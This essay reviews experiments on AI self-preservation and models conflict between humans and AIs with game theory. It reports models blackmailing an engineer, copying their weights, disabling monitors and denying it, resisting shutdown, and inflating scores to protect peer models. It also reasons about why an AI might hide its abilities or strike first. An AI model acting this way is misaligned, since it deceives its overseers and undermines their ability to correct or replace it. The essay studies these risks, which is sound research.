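A model has more reason to act on a fear of successors when it learns that its developers are about to replace it than when it is doing routine research. Researchers have staged this situation since 2024. They give a model a job, some tools and invented documents, let it discover the plan to replace it, and record what it does.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published early results on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages suggesting that it wasn't performing as intended and that its makers would soon replace it. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable a system that monitored it in about 5%, but that rate fell below 1% when Apollo removed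 the strong wording. In another test, o1's goal conflicted with what the user wanted, and it secretly altered its results to serve the goal 19% of the time. When the researchers asked about this afterwards, it denied the action or gave another explanation in 99% of cases.

Apollo described these as tests of whether o1 could scheme, not whether it normally would. They also can't separate the two dangers an incumbent faces, a threat to its goal and its own removal, because o1 faced both at once.

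### Replacements that share the model's values

Anthropic partly separated the two in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic then varied what the emails revealed about the new system.

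Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

An AI that cared only about achieving its goals would have welcomed a more capable system with the same values. The prospect of being switched off therefore seems to have been enough to cause most of the blackmail. The comparison is weak evidence of how much a successor's values matter, because a rate of 84% can't rise by more than 16 points. A milder scenario, in which Opus 4 blackmailed less often, would have made a difference easier to detect.

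Anthropic had also deliberately left Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred to argue its case by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study tested 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in a similar scenario. In one version the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and left the threat of replacement as its only conflict with the company. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, even though, according to the documents, the new system had exactly the same goals and would perform better.

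In their written reasoning, some models barely considered the new system and argued that shutting them down must be a mistake because they had served the company well. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of the affair. Some asserted that self-preservation was critical, or made up an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, how much from poor reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

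The models' doubts about the new system's priorities make the result harder to interpret. A model that doesn't believe the emails still has reason to think its successor might have different goals, whatever the researchers intended. The incumbent AI in Salib's argument would have the same doubts.

In another of Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 4 found evidence that its makers were about to retrain it for weapons work on behalf of Wagner, a Russian private military company. It copied its weights to an outside organisation and left a note saying it wanted to preserve a version without the military training. This looks like goal preservation, since the retraining threatened its values more than its existence. But Anthropic saw such copying in only a few instances, generally when the planned retraining was extremely harmful and an outside service was available to receive the weights.

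Opus 4 was much more willing to continue an escape it believed it had already begun than to start one. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference to what looked like instructions from the model's earlier self. None of this behaviour seemed to carry over to ordinary work, including research on AI safety. The attempts at self-preservation were easy to spot because the model reasoned about them openly.

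### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, tested whether models resist shutdown when no successor is involved. In the test, a model solves a series of maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learns that running the command again will shut it down. Palisade counts the model as resisting if it still answers later problems. In May 2025, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

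Palisade later extended the test to 13 models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results. With no instruction to comply, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if this interrupted its work, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Chin gives about 90% for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so Chin and Thorstad may be describing different versions of the test.

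The models in Palisade's test may have been trying to survive, or only to finish the maths problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this in a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When the team told the models that shutdown took priority and explained how to allow it, every model complied in every run. As Thorstad notes, they complied just as reliably when the team said it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. That version is more relevant to the question of successors than Palisade's test.

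When the team asked for shutdown only after the maths was finished, no model resisted. Gemini also seemed confused about the task. Its written reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle it had to solve.

Palisade's researchers largely agree that the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive. They suggest that training on maths and coding may produce this drive by rewarding correct answers even when the model ignored some instructions. But Palisade also found that models resisted more when told they would never run again. That could reflect a drive to survive, or only that a permanent shutdown would leave no chance to finish the task later.

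Some critics of DeepMind's interpretation reply that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this wish to finish a task, as with Omohundro's chess robot. But the source of the goal matters. If a user supplies the goal, the user can add that shutdown comes first, and most models then obey. A goal acquired in training, like the love of bending metal in Salib's example, might be harder to override. Palisade's test used a user-supplied goal, so it provides little evidence about whether models have lasting goals of their own.

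Thorstad argues that the study gives little reason to expect future systems to resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe. It used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and he attributes most of the resistance to one of the 13 models. He thinks most of the results for the other 12 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. His reading is fair for models that were given clear instructions. But when the instructions didn't mention shutdown, the three most capable models resisted it.

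### Protecting another model

Models sometimes act to keep other models running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper from a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that each model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that held its weights, and that doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The team never told the model to prevent the shutdown. They only gave it documents describing how the two had worked together.

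Each model protected another model in some runs, for example by inflating its marks, interfering with its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash blocked the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The models also protected uncooperative partners, though less strongly.

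Salib treats AI systems as potential rivals, but these models sided with another AI against their instructions. Unlike the agents in the July hacking incident, which helped one another to get a passing score, they had nothing obvious to gain. However, the experiment doesn't test rivalry, because the other model was typically a weak performer facing shutdown rather than a stronger system about to take over. Developers often use one model to evaluate another, so the same behaviour in real work could make old models harder to retire. It could also help a dangerous successor if the current model was asked to evaluate it and scored it too highly.

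Knowing about another model also changed how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that the other model would "lose its partner" if Flash were gone.

Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why this happens. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. The researchers also say the models may have a real motive to preserve other models, which they suggest might be "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026).

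### Contrived scenarios and imitation

Many of these experiments used situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. A 2026 study summarised by the researcher Jannes Elstner measured how much the design matters. It placed agents in four realistic settings where they could scheme to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals, and varied factors including the model, instructions, stakes and oversight. Without special prompting, the agents almost never schemed, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did so 3% of the time in one setting. Instructions written to encourage independence and pursuit of a goal could produce high rates of scheming, but wording taken from real commercial agents rarely did. Kahn describes very similar findings that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, possibly from the same study.

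These low rates suggest that a current model would rarely resist replacement in ordinary use. Anthropic also reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that it had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. But leading instructions can't explain every result. Song said that her team's prompts didn't stress the task's importance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied another model's weights when the team used agent software that companies use.

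A model might also treat a melodramatic scenario as a story and play the part that fits. Language models have learned from a lot of fiction in which machines fight shutdown. Anthropic found a related kind of imitation in early versions of Opus 4, which sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research. Anthropic thinks the model had probably trained on public transcripts of that research. Imitation may explain a behaviour such as blackmail, but the behaviour can still do harm.

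According to Chin, the *Agentic Misalignment* study found that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it treated it as a test. This counts against role-play as the main explanation, because models that were just playing along with an obvious test would probably misbehave most when they recognised one. The evidence is not decisive, because a model may not write down what it really takes the situation to be. Anthropic found that Opus 4's written reasoning often omitted important information that had influenced its behaviour.

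### What newer models do

Newer Claude models behave much better in the blackmail scenario. Chin describes Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* from May 2026, in which training Claude on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The most recent models are at or near zero. This fits UK AISI's finding that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 sabotaged safety research unprompted. But Anthropic has reported other problems in high-stakes tests, such as secretly tampering with code and altering transcripts in ways that would bias later decisions.

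In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on a benchmark of more than 1,000 scenarios. The scenarios cover seven kinds of risk, one of which is the manipulation of successor systems. Across all seven, they detected risky behaviour in 14% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Later generations did much better than earlier ones, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is real.

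The blackmail scenario is especially prone to this problem because Anthropic published it in 2025 and many people have discussed it since. A newer model may have been trained on text about it and learned which answer its developers want. A low blackmail rate in a scenario absent from the model's training data would be better evidence.

### Teaching a model to defend itself

*Teaching Claude Why* suggests that training can reduce self-preserving behaviour, but training can also create it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on answers that defended its continued operation. One answer to "Are you alive?" said that the model was not alive in the biological sense, then argued that shutting it down would waste unfinished work and what it had learned about its users.

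The researchers compared three sets of training answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the first set, then rewrote it to create a second that made the model's reasons for continuing more explicit. The answers in the third set no longer gave the model a personal stake, but still recommended keeping it running for practical reasons. The researchers trained the model three times on each set. Another AI then tested the trained models in 36 scenarios involving events such as shutdown, replacement and migration, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. A judge model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for self-preserving arguments or actions.

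The model trained on the most explicit personal reasons scored highest. In one scenario it worked at a university help desk that was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that the university leave the model available during the move. The judge gave this 8 out of 10, although the model neither refused the work nor deceived anyone.

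The comparison is imperfect because even the answers without a personal stake argued for keeping the model running. The model was also small, and it made arguments rather than taking drastic action. Still, it applied those arguments to situations it had not seen in training. It had learned the arguments directly, so it didn't need a long-term goal that shutdown would frustrate. A successor could pick up the same habit from text its predecessor wrote, even if nobody intended it to.

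De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to answer in light of a philosophy of impermanence. The training reduced harmful self-interested behaviour in staged scenarios, including copying its own weights. But further training on harmless, unrelated material could erase the improvement. A developer who had trained a model to accept replacement would therefore need to check that it still did after each further round of training.

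The character that developers choose for a model can have a similar effect. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models on three constitutions, which are lists of principles for an AI's conduct. The first described a generally helpful and harmless assistant, the second drew on Aristotle's ethics to encourage excellence, autonomy and a sense of dignity, and the third made the AI subordinate to human authority.

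The more models were trained on the Aristotelian constitution, the more they favoured such things as improving themselves, escaping constant monitoring and standing their ground. Models trained to be subordinate did this least, but it was easier to get them to help with harmful requests. Developers may therefore face a difficult choice, because a model with a strong character of its own is better at refusing to harm others but may also be more inclined to resist when its developers want to change it.

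### Evidence about feeling

These experiments can't show whether a model that resists replacement feels afraid, so researchers have begun to look inside models for more evidence. *Section 5*, a set of published notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic did this with emotion vectors, which are patterns of activity inside a model that each correspond to a particular emotion. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector appears while the model works. Anthropic looked at episodes in which the model seemed distressed, for example when it took a dishonest shortcut to a good score (reward hacking).

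According to *Model Welfare*, from the same notes, patterns linked to negative emotions appeared before some of this reward hacking. This suggests that something that works like distress might contribute to bad behaviour, which would be a practical reason to study such states. The order of events doesn't prove this, because a task that is too hard could produce both the patterns and the reward hacking.

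Such a pattern doesn't prove that the model feels anything either. A language model needs some way to represent fear to continue a story about a frightened character, and the same pattern may be active when it writes about its own shutdown. Anthropic remains deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences, but takes the possibility seriously. According to the notes, Mythos Preview is probably the most psychologically settled model the company has trained, and there is no clear cause for major concern about its welfare. It scored better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on almost every measure, but showed a slight, unexplained increase in negative emotion.

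Anthropic's assessment also relies on interviews in which models describe themselves and their circumstances. The answers are hard to interpret because a model that calmly accepts its retirement may have no objection to it, or may have learned that developers prefer calm answers. Internal measurements can partly check these answers, since they may show signs of distress that the model didn't mention, but they can't show whether the model feels anything.

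### Commitments on retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to store a report with the weights. Anthropic described keeping the weights as a small, inexpensive first step that would let it make old models available again.

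Anthropic first tried its retirement interviews on Claude Sonnet 3.6. *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (2025), a social media thread, quotes the company as describing the model as "generally neutral" about its retirement. Its responses included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had become attached to a particular model. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

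Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company still has to retire models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complicated. It lists several drawbacks of retirement: users lose models they value, researchers lose the chance to study them, and there may be risks to AI safety and to the models' welfare. If the threat of permanent deletion makes a model more likely to resist replacement, removing that threat might make the model safer. The company can therefore have a reason to make these commitments without believing that its models have feelings.

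This reasoning works best for a model that fears deletion. It helps less if the model wants to keep working, because Anthropic has promised to store the weights but not to run them indefinitely. It also doesn't address the concern that a successor might have different goals.

The model also has to believe the promise. Some of the models in *Agentic Misalignment* doubted a written assurance that their replacement had the same goals, and they might doubt one about their weights too. Claude's constitution tells it about the commitment and adds that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even if the company goes out of business. Kahn points out that reading this might give Claude the idea that preventing the deletion of models is an important goal, although the constitution never tells it to protect itself or other AIs.

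## When AI systems of unequal speed come into conflict

Anthropic's promise to keep a retired model's weights is of little use to the model unless the company will still keep that promise when the model can no longer respond to a breach. The same problem arises whenever one party is about to become much stronger than another. AI systems that run at different speeds could face an extreme form of it, because the balance of power between them might change within days.

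### What speed alone gives

A system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as its rival fits about 19 years of thought into a week. If the rival takes a day to consider an offer, the faster system has almost three years to plan for every possible answer. This speed is a large advantage in work done entirely on computers, such as searching software for weaknesses, even if the slower system would eventually reach the same conclusions.

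Other work speeds up much less. Even if thinking takes up 99% of a project's time and experiments or construction only 1%, thinking 1,000 times as fast makes the project go only about 91 times as fast. In a race to build a power station, the faster system gains little, because both sides have to wait for concrete to set.

Running an AI system faster takes more computing power. One copy running 1,000 times as fast does as much computation as 1,000 copies at normal speed. The chips that could run those 1,000 copies can't always run one copy that fast, because each step in a line of reasoning has to wait for the one before. If two systems share a fixed stock of chips, one can speed up only by slowing the other down, so computing power is likely to be one of the first things they compete for.

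Speed may be most dangerous to the slower side because progress that is gradual for a faster AI can look like a sudden jump to everyone else. If people review an AI's abilities once a month, one that thinks 1,000 times as fast as they do has about 83 years of thought between reviews. Research on the causes of war suggests that sudden jumps in power are especially likely to lead to fighting.

### Why rivals fight when both lose by it

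Two systems that want the same thing don't have to fight over it. Suppose they both want the same 100 chips, the stronger has a 0.7 chance of winning a fight, and fighting would destroy 10 of the chips. If they fought, the stronger would get 63 chips on average and the weaker 27. Any agreement that gives the stronger between 63 and 73 chips, and the weaker the rest, would be better for both than fighting.

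In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that most accounts of war don't explain why states fail to reach such agreements. Some accounts point out that no world government stops states from fighting, or that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses. But even then, a deal that matched the war's likely outcome would spare both sides the losses of fighting. Fearon finds two explanations convincing.

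One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. Proving its strength may not be an option, because an AI that reveals a flaw in its rival's software gives the rival a chance to repair it.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a trade-off between risk and return for a side that bargains without knowing its rival's strength. A larger offer is more likely to avert a war but leaves less for the side that makes it. As an invented example, suppose two AI systems dispute a stake worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The slower system thinks its rival is equally likely to have a 0.5 or a 0.8 chance of winning. The rival would accept 40 in the first case but insist on 70 in the second. If the slower system offers 70, it keeps 30. If it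 offers 40, it has an even chance of keeping 60 and an even chance of a fight worth only 10 to it, for an average of 35. It therefore offers 40, and half the time the two systems fight. If it had known that its rival was the stronger kind, it would have offered 70 and avoided the fight.

Powell argues that private information can't explain every war. After years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength well, yet many civil wars continue. In the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it went to war after becoming more confident that it could not satisfy him. Better tools for reading an AI's goals would prevent some misunderstandings, but they might similarly convince people that a system's goals were incompatible with their own.

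Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side couldn't be held to it later. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne. Control of an AI's off switch might also be indivisible. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because the two sides could take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. Powell points out that some agreement would still be better for both sides than fighting, and that the real obstacle is again that neither side can be held to it.

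### When one side is about to become stronger

In an invented example, two AI systems are rivals for a future worth 1,000, of which 100 is available now and 900 later. The slower system would have a 0.6 chance of winning a fight today, but its rival is improving quickly, so that chance will soon fall to 0.1. The winner takes everything that remains, and each side loses 50 by fighting.

| | Worth to the slower system | Worth to the faster system |
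|---|---|---|
| Fight now, over 1,000 | 0.6 × 1,000 − 50 = 550 | 0.4 × 1,000 − 50 = 350 |
| Fight later, over 900 | 0.1 × 900 − 50 = 40 | 0.9 × 900 − 50 = 760 |

To prevent a fight now, the faster system would have to offer a deal worth at least 550. It can hand over everything available today, which is worth 100. It can also promise a share of the future, but once it is stronger it can get 760 by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 140 for the slower system:

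most that peace can offer = 100 + (900 − 760) = 240

Since 240 is much less than 550, the slower system attacks. If someone could enforce an agreement, any deal that gave the slower system between 550 and 650 would be better for both than fighting. The faster system would agree to such a deal today, but the slower system can't rely on its promise, because the faster system will later be strong enough to break it.

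Powell shows that fighting breaks out whenever power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the example, the value of fighting rises by 410 for the faster system, from 350 to 760, while keeping the peace saves only 100. If the slower system's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, a peaceful settlement could give it 555, just enough to prevent an attack.

A large shift in power is less dangerous if it happens gradually. Suppose the future comes in ten equal parts, each worth 100, and the slower system's chance of winning a war falls by 0.1 from one part to the next until it reaches 0.1. The slower system can now get as much as 560 from peace, consisting of all of the first three parts and 260 of the rest. It therefore has no reason to fight, even though it ends up just as weak. But if the faster system completes all of these steps before its rival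 can respond, the slower system is in the same position as in the original example.

An advantage in striking first creates the same problem, because a side that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first. In Powell's model, if fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake, no agreement is safe when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is attacked first. A system that can finish an attack on a computer network before its rival notices could easily have such an advantage.

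Disputes over sources of power are also dangerous. A state that gives up a mountain pass, for example, will find the next demand harder to resist. A series of small concessions doesn't have to lead to war, because each changes the balance of power only slightly, but a single large shift can lead to war. AI systems can usually hand over computing power in small amounts, whereas handing over access to a system's weights is more likely to change the balance a great deal at once.

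### What could make a promise binding

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this work on war to advanced AI. It covers how AI systems might make their commitments credible and settle disputes peacefully. AI systems might be able to bind themselves to keeping promises in ways that people can't, but they could use the same ability to commit to carrying out threats.

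If the faster system could show the slower one its code, the slower system could check that the faster one intended to keep its promise, as in program equilibrium. But the faster system may change that code as it improves, so the slower system would also need to know that every later version would keep the promise. This is as hard to establish as whether an incumbent's goals will survive in its successor.

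The two systems could avoid this by merging their goals. They would build one successor that weighted each system's goals by its present strength, then shut themselves down. In the example, a successor that devoted 600 of the 1,000 to the slower system's goals would be better for both than fighting, and neither original system would remain to break the agreement. But the successor would have to keep that balance permanently, and both systems may be unable to build one that reliably does so.

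An outside party could also enforce the deal, as courts do for people. The enforcer must still be able to punish the faster system after it improves, so it can't be a party that the faster system will also overtake. It might be more practical for the faster system to give up some of its power in advance. If it let its rival control enough of its electricity supply to keep the rival's later chance of winning at 0.45, peace would again be worth more than 550 to the rival. This works without an enforcer, provided the faster system can't take the supply back or replace it.

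Sudden gains make the problem worse because they leave no time for a series of smaller agreements. So does hidden capability, because a rival that can't tell how fast a system is improving may assume the worst. The faster system has a strong reason to hide its progress, since it expects 760 from fighting later and only 350 from fighting now. Peaceful behaviour during this period is therefore weak evidence of its intentions, because a system that planned to attack later would behave the same way.

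### Humans as the slower side

Humans are in the slower system's position. They can switch today's AI systems off, but their chance of winning a conflict will fall if AI continues to improve. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) compares this to a "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian who thought that Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power made war between them inevitable. If people expect AI to become too strong to control, they have reason to act against it while they still can. An AI that foresees this has reason to act first or to hide its abilities.

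But unlike Sparta, humans are building their own rival. They can avoid a dangerous shift by not training the system that would cause it, or by allowing only small gains at a time. The limits on monthly progress that Ord mentions would give people time to study each system, and might keep each shift small enough for agreements to hold. One company or country can't do this alone if its competitors continue. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to states. It argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

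Powell describes another reason to fight that could apply to humans. A state may attack because deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Monitoring a capable AI is also a permanent expense, and it grows as the AI gets faster and produces more work to check. At some point a company might prefer to shut down a useful system, even one that had never done anything wrong.

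An incumbent AI that is about to be replaced is a declining power too. It has the most influence while its developers still need its work, and it loses most of that influence when the successor is ready. In the model, it fights only if it has a reasonable chance of winning. If that chance were 0.05 in the example, fighting now would be worth nothing to the slower system, so it would accept any peace it was offered. This may describe most of today's AI systems, which have little chance of escaping their developers' control for long, but a stronger incumbent might have more to gain by resisting.

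### The case for giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AI systems under current law. They focus on moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but might still defeat. These AIs plan strategically and have goals that partly conflict with human ones. Each side can ignore the other or attack it. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack, and anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals counts as an AI attack. Each cell of the table gives the result for the AIs first, then for humans.

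| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Humans attack because they want a better successor. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. The company gains from replacing the old system, while anyone who might help the company faces the danger if the system resists. Each side also tries to disable the other permanently, because a surviving enemy could strike back.

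Salib and Goldstein reject several simple remedies. Punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expected to be shut down. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after an attack there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. A right not to be deleted would benefit AIs at humans' expense, so AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last. A company could also respect the right while giving nearly all of its computers to the AI's successor.

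Such a right may not prevent conflict even if everyone respects it. If the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of it to make obedience worthwhile for AIs. Humans would then keep less than 2,999, but they could get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce an agreement of this size, and both sides gain from it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than it could have by attacking. But if either side expects the other to attack, it still does best to attack too, so the new game is a stag hunt. The law could help by showing AIs that humans intend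 to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these cases all involved humans, and no side could become 1,000 times as fast as the other.

The model may make trade look more secure than it would be. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But if either side expects trading to end, its expected gains are limited. At 3 per trade, they exceed the 5,000 prize for attacking only if the chance that each trade is the last is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance each year that trading ends. An AI that expects its company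 to replace it within a year or two would expect to gain far less than 5,000, unless it could keep trading afterwards or its trades were larger or more frequent. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 however rich the other side has become, although wealth gained through trade would presumably be worth stealing.

Another objection is that a much faster and more capable AI would have no use for human workers. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue even if AIs are better at everything, because the AIs' time is valuable. An AI might prefer to pay people to maintain its servers and use its own computing power for something more profitable. This argument fails if AIs are short of something that people need to stay alive, such as energy. An AI might then gain more from taking the energy than from anything people could do for it.

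AIs could also use their earnings to become too powerful to need humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and deny them any right to reproduce or to broad privacy. They would impose heavy penalties based on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They argue that if rights affect the danger, they are more likely to reduce it than increase it, because moderately powerful AIs without rights would almost certainly attack. That conclusion depends on the game they chose to model relations between humans and AIs without rights. They acknowledge that those relations might be closer to a stag hunt, in which peace would already be possible and granting rights would help less.

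These rights would make becoming obsolete less dangerous for an incumbent. It could save money while it was useful and pay for its own computing after its company had switched to a successor. But the rights would protect it from the successor only while someone could make the successor obey the law.

### Who would side with whom

Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. They justify grouping the AIs by suggesting that there may at first be only one advanced AI, and that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. But existing AIs and their successors may have different goals and abilities, so they may not be on the same side.

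Humans and an incumbent AI have a common interest in stopping a successor that shares neither side's goals. The incumbent can read the successor's work at closer to the successor's own speed than humans can, while humans control the power supply, the chips and the law. But each side wants a successor that serves it, so they may agree only on what to prevent. Humans could also retire the incumbent once the danger is over, so it might help only if it trusted them to keep their promises, or if it already had property or other protection that they couldn't easily take away.

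AIs could instead unite against humans, since humans can switch any of them off and own the computers that all of them want. In the peer-preservation experiments, models sometimes protected one another without being told to. Lasting cooperation between systems of unequal speed would be harder. If they defeated humanity, the faster AI would keep getting further ahead, and the courts and human owners that had restrained it would be gone. The slower AI therefore has reason to refuse such an alliance unless the two share goals or can make a permanently binding agreement.

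If no promise is credible, each side may act for itself. An incumbent might try to escape, a successor might hide its abilities, and people might shut both down. This outcome requires the least trust, but in most of these models it is the worst for everyone.

Each side in a conflict might include both humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two rival groups of people each aligned an AI with their own narrow interests, the AIs would be in conflict too. A company or government that wanted to overtake a rival might then work closely with its own AI against the rival's people and AI. In that case, an existing AI might willingly help build its successor, because its side would lose without one.

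### A lead too large to contest

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a large enough lead could end the competition. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could use it to establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, and then prevent any rival from catching up.

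Bostrom considers the objection that a leader might not use such an advantage. The United States, for example, was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and didn't use them to take over the world. He replies that people and governments usually avoid risking everything for a chance at much more, and that they have to deal with internal disagreement. An AI that could always use more resources for its goals and was sure of winning might not have these reasons to hold back.

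In the invented example, a decisive lead reduces the slower system's chance of winning later to zero and lets the leader win without losing anything. If the slower system keeps the peace, it can then count on only the 100 available today. Fighting the leader is pointless once it has this lead. A rival has the most reason to attack just before then, provided it can see the lead coming and still has a chance of winning.

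Speed alone might not give an AI such a lead. Salib and Goldstein argue that before an AI could ignore the losses from fighting, it would need weapons that were cheap, left valuable resources intact and worked too quickly for people to respond, even by destroying those resources out of spite. Thinking 1,000 times as fast could help an AI design such weapons, but it would still have to build and test them. It might win a fight over computer networks much sooner and then use the captured machines to prepare for the rest of the conflict.

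What happens to everyone else then depends entirely on the winner's goals. An agreement could protect an incumbent from a successor with different goals only if it was binding before the successor pulled ahead.
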